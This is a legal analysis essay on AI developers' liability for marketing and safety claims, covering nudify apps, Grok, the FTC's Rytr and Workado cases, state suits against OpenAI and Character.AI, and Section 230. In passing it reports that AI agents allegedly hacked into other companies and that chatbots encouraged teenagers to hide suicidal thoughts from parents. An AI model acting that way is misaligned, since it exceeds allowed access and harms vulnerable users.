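Apps that turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude usually leave little doubt about their purpose, and an operator that sells one by promising to undress women can't credibly say that customers misused it. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 such websites in August 2024 and obtained a settlement from one of them in 2025. His complaint quoted one site that asked why anyone would waste time taking a woman on dates when the site could "get her nudes". In June 2025, Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind CrushAI, another such app, to stop it from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said the company had repeatedly evaded its checks on adverts.

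Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a harder case because most of what people do with it is lawful. In August 2025 xAI released an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting for sexual content. Around the new year, users of X asked Grok to edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or underwear, and Grok posted the results publicly. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on 14 January 2026 and pointed out that xAI had used the spicy mode as a selling point. The writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI the next day, alleging that Grok had made sexualised images of her, including one from a photograph taken when she was 14.

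The promotion here is weaker evidence than it first appears. Adults can lawfully make sexual images of invented people, so "spicy" advertises a lawful use as well as an unlawful one. Musk also shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini while the trend was spreading. That may have encouraged the trend, but his consent to the image was not in doubt. He later warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, and xAI can cite that warning much as Cox cited its warning letters.

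The evidence on safeguards is worse for xAI. It first responded by limiting image generation on X to paying subscribers, and only days later said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Under *Grokster*, the lack of a filter and profit from misuse can support other evidence of intent but can't replace it. Plaintiffs who lack clearer evidence that xAI invited the misuse are therefore likely to do better with design claims, where the delay matters.

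Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if it puts a system on the market either for that purpose or without reasonable measures to prevent such material. An advert is strong evidence under the first prohibition but almost irrelevant under the second, since a provider with blameless marketing can still be liable for weak filters. Under American copyright law after *Cox*, by contrast, weak filters alone do not make a provider liable, and evidence of inducement such as an advert matters more.

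### Rytr

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) once came close to the European position. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with dozens of functions, one of which wrote reviews and testimonials. A subscriber could type a few words and get a review full of details they had never supplied. In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of giving its customers the means to deceive shoppers, noting that some subscribers had generated thousands of reviews. Rytr settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the final order that December barred it from offering any service dedicated to, or promoted as, generating reviews.

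Two of the five commissioners dissented. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, objected to treating a tool as illegal "merely because of the possibility that someone might use it for fraud". Ferguson became the FTC's chairman in January 2025, and in December the agency set the order aside. It concluded that the original complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation.

The agency's first position had some basis, because a review that invents the customer's experience is false as soon as a customer posts it. In that respect, the function is a little like NVIDIA's scripts. But an honest customer could also use it to get a first draft and correct the details, and the case rested on what the tool could produce, not on anything Rytr had urged people to do with it. An advert promising large numbers of five-star reviews within hours would have made the original complaint much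 harder to withdraw. Developers can't take much comfort from the reversal, because it shows that an agency's view of a tool can change with its leadership.

### Gun marketing

Gunmakers have faced these questions longer than AI developers. Since 2005 a federal statute has protected them from most suits over crimes that other people commit with their guns. One exception covers a maker that knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns, if that violation caused the harm.

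In *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019), families of people murdered at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 used this exception against Bushmaster, which made the killer's rifle. They said the company had advertised a military-style weapon to civilians for attacking people, with slogans such as "Forces of opposition, bow down". Connecticut's Supreme Court let the claim go ahead by four votes to three, because the state's law against unfair trade practices applied to such adverts. The majority warned that proving the link between the adverts and the massacre could be a "Herculean task". The killer's mother had bought the rifle, and the families would have had to show that the marketing influenced her son. The families never had to prove this, because the insurers of Remington, Bushmaster's owner, settled for $73 million in 2022.

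Mexico made a broader argument in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). It said that American gunmakers aided the dealers who illegally supplied Mexican cartels, citing in part products that appealed to cartel members, including pistols with Spanish names and designs drawn from Mexican history. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Elena Kagan observed that such guns are also popular with many law-abiding buyers. The Court had little doubt that the makers knew some dealers were breaking the law, but Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the gunmakers took part in the illegal sales or treated those dealers differently from others.

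An AI developer is in a similar position if it advertises a feature that appeals to lawful and unlawful users alike. "Spicy" is more like the Spanish-named pistols than like Bushmaster's advert. A developer that adopted Bushmaster's approach, and advertised its chatbot by showing someone using it to torment a former partner, would face much greater legal risk, though each victim would still need to connect the advert to the person who did the harm. Copyright plaintiffs have an easier task here, because under *Grokster* the message proves the company's purpose even if the infringer never saw it.

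### Three versions of Alder's advert

In statement (a), Alder promises that its assistant "never says no". Suppose first that the full advert reads "Never says no to another draft" and shows a couple revising their wedding invitations for the ninth time. Nobody could take this as encouragement to infringe copyright or make fake nude images of anyone. If a customer did either, the advert would not be evidence that Alder intended it.

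The original wording is more of a problem for Alder because it helps to show that misuse was foreseeable. But it names no unlawful use, so it would probably not count as inducement without other evidence. That evidence could come from Alder's files. Grokster put hidden codes in its website so that people searching for "Napster" would find it. If Alder had bought search adverts for the phrase "undress app", or a marketing memo described the target customer as someone whom other assistants had refused, the same three words would look like part of a plan to encourage misuse.

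Now suppose the advert reads "Other apps won't undress your ex. Alder never says no." Alder names the unlawful use and targets customers who want it but can't get it elsewhere, as StreamCast did with Napster's users. Alder's terms of use would not help much, because a company can hardly rely on a prohibition while encouraging customers to ignore it.

In the European Union, Alder could face legal trouble even if it advertised the assistant for making wedding invitations. The advert would be no defence if the assistant digitally undressed real people on request and Alder had taken no reasonable measures to prevent it.

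## Deceptive claims about safety

In a deception case, the developer's statement is itself the unlawful act, whereas in a negligence or inducement suit it is evidence of something else, such as what the company foresaw or wanted. If Alder advertised its assistant as safe for teenagers when it wasn't, a state could sue over the advert before any teenager came to harm.

### The federal test for deception

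The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement that many state courts follow. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC presumes that claims about health and safety are material. It doesn't have to prove that an advert misled anyone or that the company meant it to.

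An advert can be literally true and still deceive if its overall impression is misleading. If it targets a particular group, such as children, the test is how an ordinary member of that group would understand it.

Consumers can read more into the word "safe" than the advertiser intends. Firestone once advertised "the safe tire", and in a survey about 15% of tyre buyers took this to mean that every Firestone tyre was free of defects. In *Firestone v. FTC* (1973), a federal appeal court upheld the FTC's finding that the advertising was deceptive, even though no manufacturer could guarantee this. Similarly, if a developer calls its chatbot safe, some parents will conclude that it would never discuss methods of suicide with their child.

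### Unsupported claims and omissions

The FTC requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for any factual claim before making it, so a company that guesses that its product is safe breaks the rule even if the guess turns out to be right. How much evidence it needs depends on the product, the cost of getting the evidence and the damage if the claim is wrong. For health and safety claims, the FTC usually expects competent scientific tests, and a company that says "tests show" must have the tests.

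The FTC has acted against deceptive claims by AI companies. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the model was trained mainly on academic writing and was only 53% accurate in an independent test on general text. The final order, issued in August 2025, forbids Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence. The same FTC leadership later withdrew the order against Rytr, but that order concerned what customers might do with a tool rather than what the company had said about it.

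It is harder to punish a company for staying silent about a risk than for making an unsupported claim. In *International Harvester* (1984), the FTC considered tractors whose fuel caps could blow off and spray burning petrol, which had injured a small number of farmers. The manufacturer had known for years and had not properly warned its customers. The commissioners held that the silence was unfair but not deceptive, since buyers don't usually assume that a product has no rare dangers. But an advert that praises a chatbot's medical knowledge and leaves out that it often gives wrong advice is a misleading half-truth.

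### Differences between state laws

Florida's test is close to the FTC's, and its statute requires courts to give great weight to the FTC's interpretations. Iowa's statute is stricter on companies because an advertised benefit is deceptive if the company had no reasonable basis for it, and the company has to prove that it had one. Kansas also prohibits claims without a reasonable basis, and separately prohibits wilful exaggeration about a material fact.

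In California, by contrast, a court held in the *King Bio* case (2003) that only public prosecutors can demand an advertiser's evidence, and that a private plaintiff has to prove the advertising is false or misleading. Adam Raine's parents include an unfair competition claim in their suit against OpenAI. Where that claim relies on OpenAI's promises about safety filters, they have to show that the promises misled people, while Iowa's attorney general can ask OpenAI to produce its tests.

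Some states have also barred large developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and nonprofits are using California's unfair competition law against five frontier developers, but those disputes aren't about what parents learn from advertising.

States can also seek a penalty for each violation, while the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. According to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, the FTC opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children in September 2025, but state attorneys general have made clear they won't wait for the federal government to act.

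### Puffery, opinion and checkable fact

Puffery is vague praise that no reasonable buyer relies on, and whether a phrase counts can depend on the words around it. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), an appeal court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own but became a factual claim once Papa John's ran it beside adverts comparing the two companies' dough and sauce. Papa John's still won, because Pizza Hut had not shown that the claim affected what people bought.

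A judge drew a similar line on safety in *L.A. Taxi Cooperative v. Uber* (2015). The judge treated Uber's slogan about going the distance to put people first as puffery, but not its claim to be setting "the strictest safety standards possible", because customers could conclude from it that an Uber ride was measurably safer than a taxi. The judge also excluded remarks Uber's spokespeople had made to journalists, since these were part of news coverage rather than adverts. That part of the ruling could help AI developers, because much of what their executives say about safety appears in interviews.

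Altman's "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" falls between these examples. Customers wouldn't take "team" or "in your pocket" literally, and "expert" is common advertising praise. But "Ph.D. level" suggests a testable standard, and OpenAI regularly publishes its models' scores on difficult exams. If Altman used the line beside those scores, a court could read it as a claim that GPT-5 performs like a qualified specialist. Even then, the claim might be true of the exams and still mislead customers, who expect a specialist to be reliable as well as clever.

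In its 2024 case against DoNotPay, the FTC treated the company's advertisement of "the world's first robot lawyer" as a factual claim. DoNotPay also promised specific legal documents, and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its service matched a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled for $193,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

Florida's complaint lists, among its examples of overselling, OpenAI's claim that its agent "notably surpasses human performance" on realistic data science tasks. This is the easiest to check of the OpenAI claims the complaint quotes, but Florida offers no evidence that it is false.

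"We take safety seriously" is closer to an opinion. Under the FTC's policy, an opinion can still deceive if the speaker doesn't hold it, or if reasonable listeners would take it to imply facts that aren't true. The sentence would probably count as puffery if Alder had a safety team that was often overruled. It could mislead if Alder had dissolved the team and run no tests, since most people would assume that a company that takes safety seriously does at least some testing. A plaintiff would have a much easier case against "we test every model for self-harm before release".

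### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida's complaint has ten counts. Four fall under the state's consumer protection statute. They allege unfair, unconscionable or deceptive practices, and the collection of children's data in breach of federal privacy rules, which the state treats as another unfair practice. Five are claims that an injured person might bring: negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn and fraudulent misrepresentation. The last is public nuisance, meaning harm to the health or safety of the community.

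In the deception count, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, capable of complex tasks and adequately tested, and failed to warn of the dangers. The office also alleges that ChatGPT misrepresents itself as having human characteristics when it uses "I" and emotional language.

The adverts about the farm and the tamale business are the weaker part of this count, because they show people succeeding with ChatGPT in ways that presumably do happen. Florida also cites social media posts that encourage people to use ChatGPT to manage their health, which are more promising for the state. It contrasts these posts with a 2026 study in which people who used AI systems, including ChatGPT, got their diagnosis wrong as often as people who worked it out alone. This doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone worse off, but it is decent evidence against a promise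 that it helps. The state also cites a study in which about 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news contained errors, although that study covered several companies' products.

The state contrasts OpenAI's safety claims with accounts from inside the company to show that the claims were hollow. OpenAI said safety is "core to our mission", but Leike told the board in an email that it ranked third among the company's priorities, with product and revenue first and AI capabilities second. OpenAI announced that a team working on the control of future AI would get 20% of its computing power, but the complaint alleges that the team got 1% to 2%, mostly on the oldest chips. Although OpenAI's published safety framework required extensive evaluation, the team responsible for it later admitted, according to the complaint, that the testing of GPT-4o had been "squeezed".

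These pairs are less useful to the state than they appear, because a deception claim needs a specific promise that consumers cared about. The pledge on computing power was specific, but few parents choose a chatbot based on how much computing power its developer devotes to research. The phrase "core to our mission" reached more people but is probably too vague. The framework comes closest to meeting the test because it described a procedure that staff say the company rushed, but hardly any consumers had read it. Florida can argue that parents care about the testing behind a safety claim even if they never see the document that describes it.

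Timing is also a problem for the state, because the internal accounts mostly concern 2022 to 2024. OpenAI had released several newer models by June 2026, when Florida copied "Built with safety in mind" from the parental-controls page. The complaint doesn't date the post that says ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default". To prove that post misleading, the state needs to show how ChatGPT treated teenagers when OpenAI published it, and the rushed launch of an older model doesn't show that. Still, the post is the statement that best supports the state's case. It addresses parents on a subject they care about, and "by default" can be checked by seeing whether the protections are on without anyone changing a setting. Florida alleges that OpenAI doesn't verify ages, and that parents get alerts only if they link their account to their child's, and then only in "limited situations".

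The fraud count relies on the same post. It alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, but "should have known" is normally too weak for fraud. It also alleges that Florida consumers relied on OpenAI's assurances, without naming any of them. The deception count is safer for the state because it requires neither knowledge nor reliance.

### Altman's personal liability

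The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First Nation State Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announced the case as the first by any state. In the complaint, the state says it wants to hold Altman liable for "reckless and willful conduct", and nine of the ten counts name him as well as OpenAI.

Under the test that federal courts use in FTC cases, and that Florida courts have largely followed, an executive is personally liable for a company's deception only if they took part in it or had authority to control it. To make the executive pay money, the agency must also show that they knew or should have known about the deception. Florida's complaint follows this test, alleging that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production, overruled the staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o, and "controlled, directed, approved, and ratified" the unlawful conduct.

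A chief executive nearly always has authority over a company's advertising, so the dispute will be mostly about what Altman knew. To prove knowledge, the state relies on accounts of his dealings with his board. In one, he told OpenAI's president in 2023 that, according to legal advice, a new model didn't need a safety review, and the company's general counsel replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". If true, this is useful evidence that Altman knew a review had not happened, but it doesn't show what he knew about statements to parents.

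The complaint also makes older allegations. It describes grievances among staff at Altman's first company, Loopt, and a dispute over how many people used its app. It also quotes a former colleague at the investment firm Y Combinator who said Altman "had been lying to us all the time". Courts generally exclude evidence of past lies if its only purpose is to suggest that the person lied again, so a jury may never hear most of these allegations.

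The fraud count doesn't name Altman. It depends on the company's posts about safety for teenagers, and the complaint doesn't allege that he wrote them. His own best-known sales line, about Ph.D. level experts, concerns ability rather than safety. Naming him in the suit still helps the state with evidence, because his remarks from before OpenAI existed are admissible against him personally. Texas also named Altman when it sued in October 2026, and it too alleges breaches of consumer protection law, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

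### The eight suits of October 2026

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. All but Arizona's are Republicans, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes, and the group is much smaller than the 42 who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. That litigation ended in August with an $18 billion settlement, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026).

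Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight complaints contain long identical passages and that the states share the same lawyers. The states mainly allege that OpenAI had no basis for claiming that ChatGPT was safe, especially in its statements to parents. They also say that OpenAI wrongly called the product trustworthy and reliable and collected children's data without proper consent. Like Florida's complaint, theirs describe a façade of safety that includes the company's nonprofit origins and its pledge of computing power.

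They also challenge the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app. This may be the strongest claim in the suits, because a rating is specific and parents use it to decide what a child may install. The state would have to show that the rating misdescribed what the app did with 13-year-olds. OpenAI could reply that an app store's categories were never meant as a guarantee about every conversation.

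The states' suits differ mostly because of state law. Iowa has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, after the company admitted that agents had hacked into other companies. Montana adds a privacy claim. Nebraska relies on three statutes, including one on the design of online services for children (Carolino, 2026, *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, according to Levy.

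Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said that suing separately lets each state use its own consumer law, and Nebraska's said he wanted Nebraska parents on the jury (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Separate suits increase the pressure on OpenAI, but also the chance of inconsistent results. Counting Florida's case, nine state courts may now have to decide whether much the same statements are deceptive. A judge in Iowa could demand OpenAI's evidence for a slogan that a judge in another state dismisses as puffery.

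The states want penalties, damages and orders that would change how ChatGPT works. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. A court that finds an advert deceptive can easily order a company to stop running it. That finding would make it much harder to justify an order about research on future models, though the states might have better grounds under Iowa's separate count.

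Before the suit, the Iowa Attorney General's *Retention of Special Counsel* recommended hiring a private law firm on a contingent fee, under which the lawyers take a share of whatever the state recovers. This arrangement has no bearing on whether the adverts were misleading, though companies often say that such fees encourage weak suits, which may be a fair criticism of the policy.

OpenAI responded that its age-specific protections were "industry-leading" and that many other AI products lacked them. It pointed to parental controls, break reminders and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it had introduced in August, and added that "no system can be perfect". According to Levy, it also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that they spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average.

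OpenAI's protections are a good answer to any claim that it did nothing. The average usage figure is a weaker answer, because most teenagers could spend five minutes a day on homework while a few spend hours talking about suicide, and the states' cases are about those few. "Industry-leading" is a comparative claim about safety, and prosecutors challenged Uber for using the same phrase about its background checks. OpenAI is probably protected here because it used the phrase with journalists, but it would need evidence before using it in an advert.

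### Kentucky v. Character Technologies

In January 2026 Kentucky sued the company behind Character.AI in Franklin Circuit Court. The state's attorney general, Russell Coleman, alleges that the chatbot "preys upon children's inability to distinguish between real and artificial 'friends.'" Route Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026) reports that the suit invokes the state's consumer protection and data protection statutes and asks the court to bar further deceptive or unfair practices. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*, the suit also names the company's owners and alleges that the app lacks meaningful age checks and effective filters.

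Part of the alleged deception happens inside the conversation, when a character behaves like a friend. Character.AI can answer that it displays notices saying its characters aren't real people and that users should treat what they say as fiction. That is probably enough for an adult. But if the company aims the app at children, or knows that many use it, the question is what a reasonable child would understand after weeks of talking to a character that says it misses them. A notice at the top of the screen is easy to ignore when the messages below contradict it.

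Bloomberg Government called the complaint a template that other states could adapt to their own consumer, privacy and children's codes. Nebraska's suit against OpenAI combines claims under such codes. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, makes the legal point behind all these cases, that no law has an exemption for AI.

### OpenAI's best defences

Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach, one of the attorneys general suing OpenAI, complained in an earlier letter to AI developers of "vague promises about product safety" and "buzz words", according to his office. OpenAI's lawyers can cite the letter to argue that the promises were too vague for reasonable consumers to rely on. Kobach can answer that Kansas law covers wilful exaggeration, and that a developer can clearly promise that a product is safe while being vague about how.

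A second defence is that reasonable parents know no product is perfectly safe. "Helps keep teens safe" is a modest claim, and it is true if the protections prevent some harm, just as seat belts help keep people safe even though some people die wearing them. *Firestone* makes this argument risky, but the phrase in that case, "the safe tire", was bolder. Much will depend on evidence that neither side has yet shown a court, such as a survey of what parents think the sentence means and figures on how often the protections fail.

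OpenAI can also argue that it told users the truth, because ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes, even though the adverts don't. The FTC holds that fine print doesn't correct a misleading headline, and that a company may break the law if it attracts customers with a deceptive advert and tells them the truth later. The notice should still defeat most complaints about a bad recipe or a wrong date, because users see it while using the product. It is a poor defence against a complaint about suicide, since parents who read "can make mistakes" will think of factual errors.

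### Warnings as disclosure and as proof of knowledge

Disclosing a risk in a system card does even less to correct a misleading safety claim. When Florida quotes the GPT-4 technical report to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks, OpenAI could reply that it hardly concealed what it published. But that reply works only for people who were likely to see the report, and parents looking at an advert were unlikely to.

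In a deception claim, a court considers what the consumer understood, so a prominent warning can defeat the claim and an obscure one does almost nothing. If the claim depends on what the company knew, an obscure warning is just as good as evidence. A developer that discloses risks only in technical documents therefore supplies evidence of its knowledge and gets little protection. The document can even expose it to Florida's penalty for wilful violations, because a company that advertises safety after publishing its own failure rate will struggle to argue that it couldn't have known the advert was misleading.

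In October 2026, Altman told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits, and Bird quoted this when she announced Iowa's suit. The remark is some evidence that he knew people would come to harm. But it is also a public admission that the technology isn't harmless, so it fits poorly with a claim that OpenAI hid the danger. It does little to help the states prove either knowledge or concealment, because he didn't specify which bad things he meant or say that ChatGPT would harm children.

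### A parent reads Alder's advert and system card

Suppose the mother of the injured 15-year-old saw Alder's advert, statement (a), and read its system card, statement (c), before letting her daughter use the assistant.

"Never says no" doesn't promise safety, so it didn't mislead the mother about that. The card suggests that the slogan is false, since an assistant that passes 98% of self-harm tests presumably refuses many requests. A customer who wanted an assistant that never refuses might complain, but a court would probably call the slogan puffery. The card also disclosed the 2% failure rate, so if that figure is accurate and gives a fair picture, the mother can't say that Alder hid the risk from her. The card still proves that Alder knew of the failures, which helps her daughter's negligence claim, although Alder would argue that the mother shared the blame because she had read the card.

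The mother's position improves if the card was a half-truth, for example if the 2% came from tests with single questions and Alder's staff knew the assistant failed 10% of the time in conversations lasting more than an hour. She would then have a better deception claim than a parent who never opened the card, because she read a precise number about the danger she cared about and it misled her.

Pieces Technologies, which sells hospitals software that summarises patients' records, advertised a severe error rate below one in 100,000. The state of Texas said the figure was probably inaccurate. In a 2024 settlement, the company denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it defines and calculates any such measure it advertises.

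If the advert instead said "Safe for your teenager", a parent who saw only the advert would have a strong claim, because Alder knew of the failures and the system card never reached her. The mother who read both would have a weaker claim. A state could sue over the advert in either case, since the test is what reasonable parents would understand and few of them read system cards. It would then use the card to argue that Alder should have known the advert was misleading.

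## Platform immunity and a platform's own promises

Most of the claims described so far assume that a court can hold a company responsible for what appears on its service. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act often prevents this when a website or app carries other people's posts, whatever the company knew. But it doesn't excuse a company from keeping its own promises, so in these cases a promise in the terms of use can matter more than internal warnings.

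### Whom Section 230 protects

In 1995 a New York court held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's libel, reasoning that Prodigy acted as a publisher because it removed some offensive messages. Under that rule, a service that removed nothing would have been safer. Congress passed Section 230 the next year so that services could moderate what users posted without becoming liable for everything they missed.

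In the federal Ninth Circuit, which includes California, Section 230 protects a defendant if three conditions are met: the defendant provides or uses an online service, the claim would treat it as the publisher or speaker of the information at issue, and somebody else provided that information. Almost every website and app meets the first condition, so disputes concern the other two.

Whether a claim treats a company as a publisher depends on the duty the company allegedly broke. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of two teenagers who died in a speeding car sued over a Snapchat feature that let users overlay their speed on a photo. Many users believed that Snapchat would reward them for passing 100 mph. The court let the suit proceed because Snap's duty to design a safe product did not depend on what any user wrote.

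Under the third part, a company loses protection for content that it is responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing. Roommates.com required people seeking shared housing to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children by choosing from a set list of answers. The court held in 2008 that the site had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory profiles. But a company isn't responsible for developing content merely because people misuse a neutral tool.

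Judge Ryan Nelson thinks courts were wrong to treat a company's knowledge as irrelevant. In a concurring opinion in the Ninth Circuit's *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), he pointed out that a bookseller who knows that a book is libellous has traditionally been liable for selling it. He argued that protecting internet companies that knowingly profit from unlawful posts seems to encourage "willful blindness".

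### Who writes a chatbot's answers

Whether Section 230 covers a chatbot depends mainly on who provided its answer. Developers can argue that the user supplied the request, other people wrote the text the model learned from, and the chatbot is a tool that rearranges what they provided. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that courts would keep extending Section 230 as far as possible, and that some already protect companies whose algorithms are "content neutral".

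The opposing argument relies on the words "in part". Even if users and other writers contributed, the developer's system composed the sentence. In the Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, Krista Baughman adds that a falsehood may not have existed in any form until the chatbot produced it. She cites law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also build sentences from words they have encountered, and are still liable for libel. According to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court argument, though not in a ruling, that AI-written content "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content".

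The second argument seems better for most of the harms in these lawsuits. A developer can plausibly say that somebody else provided the libel when its chatbot accurately quotes a libellous web page, but nobody else wrote the words when the chatbot invents a criminal conviction or encourages a teenager to keep his suicidal thoughts from his parents.

The closest rulings concern advertising. In March 2026 a California federal judge refused to apply Section 230 in *Bouck v. Meta* because Meta's AI had allegedly contributed to the text of other people's adverts. Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs lost anyway, because federal securities law displaced their claims. It contrasts the ruling with *Suddeth*, in which Meta's defence succeeded because the plaintiffs had complained about algorithms that amplified content. Crowell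 & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes an earlier ruling, *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), that a website keeps its protection when it uses AI to moderate posts. These cases suggest that a company keeps Section 230 protection when its AI selects or removes what others wrote, but risks losing it when the AI does the writing.

Courts are becoming more reluctant to end such cases early, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026). Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google also failed in July to end a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI. Congress could settle whether Section 230 immunity covers AI companies, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill by Senator Josh Hawley that would have denied it to them.

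Developers' marketing weakens their claim to Section 230 immunity. A company that sells its chatbot as a team of experts in the user's pocket will struggle to persuade a judge that the chatbot only passes on what strangers have written. If courts treat the answers as the developer's own, Section 230 does not protect the developer, and evidence of foreseeability and knowledge counts as it would against a carmaker. Whether the First Amendment protects the answers as speech is a separate question.

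Section 230 will still matter to AI companies that host what their users publish. X, for example, carries people's posts alongside pictures that Grok made. A court could protect X from a claim over the posts and still let a claim over the pictures proceed.

### Promises that survived Section 230

The leading case on promises is *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009). Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend put up fake Yahoo profiles of her with nude photographs, and strange men began to approach her. EFF's *Barnes v. Yahoo!, Inc* recounts that Yahoo ignored her requests until the day before a local news programme was due to cover the story. Its director of communications then phoned, she said, and promised to personally see that the profiles were removed, but Yahoo left them up.

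Barnes made two claims over Yahoo's failure to remove the profiles. The first was that Yahoo had taken on the job of removing them and done it carelessly. The Ninth Circuit rejected this claim because removing content is what publishers do. The second relied on promissory estoppel, a doctrine under which courts enforce a promise that somebody reasonably relied on. The court allowed this claim because Yahoo's duty came from its promise, even though it had promised to do something publishers do.

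In *Calise*, Facebook users sued Meta after seeing scam adverts on the site and paying for goods that never came or looked nothing like the picture. Citing internal documents and press investigations, they alleged that Meta knew nearly 30% of adverts from China broke its own rules and told staff to ignore violations. Their negligence claim still failed, because Meta could have met the alleged duty only by vetting other people's adverts. But Meta's terms said that it would "take appropriate action" against harmful conduct, and the court held that Section 230 did not bar a claim for breaking that promise.

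*Court Fetishizes Facebook's TOS Statement That It Takes "Appropriate" Content Moderation Actions*, by Goldman, describes how the internal evidence supported the claim that Meta broke its promise. In September 2025 the trial judge held that encouraging scam advertisers and telling staff to ignore known scam accounts would plausibly breach it. The judge also refused to enforce the cap on damages in Meta's terms. Goldman objects that the wording may only have listed what Meta was allowed to do, and that nobody can say what "appropriate" requires. In January 2026 the judge allowed Meta to seek an early appeal.

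The Ninth Circuit's *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies, Inc.* (2024) extended the principle to misrepresentation. YOLO was an app for sending anonymous messages through Snapchat, popular with teenagers. New users saw a notice that the app would ban people for inappropriate use and reveal the identity of anyone who sent harassing messages. Carson Bride received humiliating messages for weeks, searched for a way to identify the senders, and killed himself in June 2020. YOLO allegedly never revealed anyone's identity. It had at most ten staff for ten million users, and the judges doubted that it had ever intended to keep these promises.

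The court dismissed the claims that an anonymous messaging app for teenagers was defective, because the harm came from other users' messages. It let the misrepresentation claims proceed, holding that Section 230 does not protect companies from "breaking their promises". The judges added that not every breach of a company's own terms is grounds for a lawsuit.

### How specific a promise must be

Six months later the same court ruled against a boy who had joined Grindr, a dating app for gay and bisexual men, at 15 by claiming to be an adult. He alleged that four men raped him on consecutive days after the app matched him with them. Three of the men received criminal sentences. He relied on Grindr's statement that it had designed the app "to create a safe and secure environment for its users". The judges rejected this claim for two reasons, according to FindLaw's text of *Doe v. Grindr Inc*.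 Section 230 covered the statement because it described Grindr's moderation policy, and in any case the statement was "too general to be enforced".

The YOLO case then went back to a trial judge, who set a stricter standard than the appeal ruling had suggested. The families lost twice, even though YOLO had stopped defending itself. *The YOLO Remand Shows Why the 9th Circuit Should Stop Carving Up Section 230* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the rulings of March and May 2026 at length. The judge contrasted YOLO's notices with a claim that a moisturiser is oil-free. YOLO would act only if something else happened first, and the judge found terms such as "harassing messages" and "inappropriate usage" too subjective to show when that condition was met. The notices were also addressed to bullies, warning them of the consequences, and made no commitment to their victims. The judge dismissed the case, though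 the families can appeal.

Meta's promise of "appropriate action" has, surprisingly, held up better in court so far than YOLO's words about "harassing messages", though it is at least as vague. One difference is that terms of use are addressed to every user who accepts them, including the victims of scams. Another is that Meta allegedly told staff to ignore known scammers, which would break the promise on any sensible reading of "appropriate", so the judge did not need to define the word. Each ruling is one trial judge's decision, and a higher court may reverse either.

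A company's promise is therefore most likely to count if it was made to the person who later sues and commits the company to a definite act, in circumstances that a court can recognise without redoing the company's moderation decisions. Yahoo's promise by phone met all these conditions. A vaguer promise may be enough if the company did the opposite of what it said. Companies can easily avoid being bound, however. Brooks Pierce notes that the *Barnes* court advised them to "disclaim any intention to be bound" in their policies.

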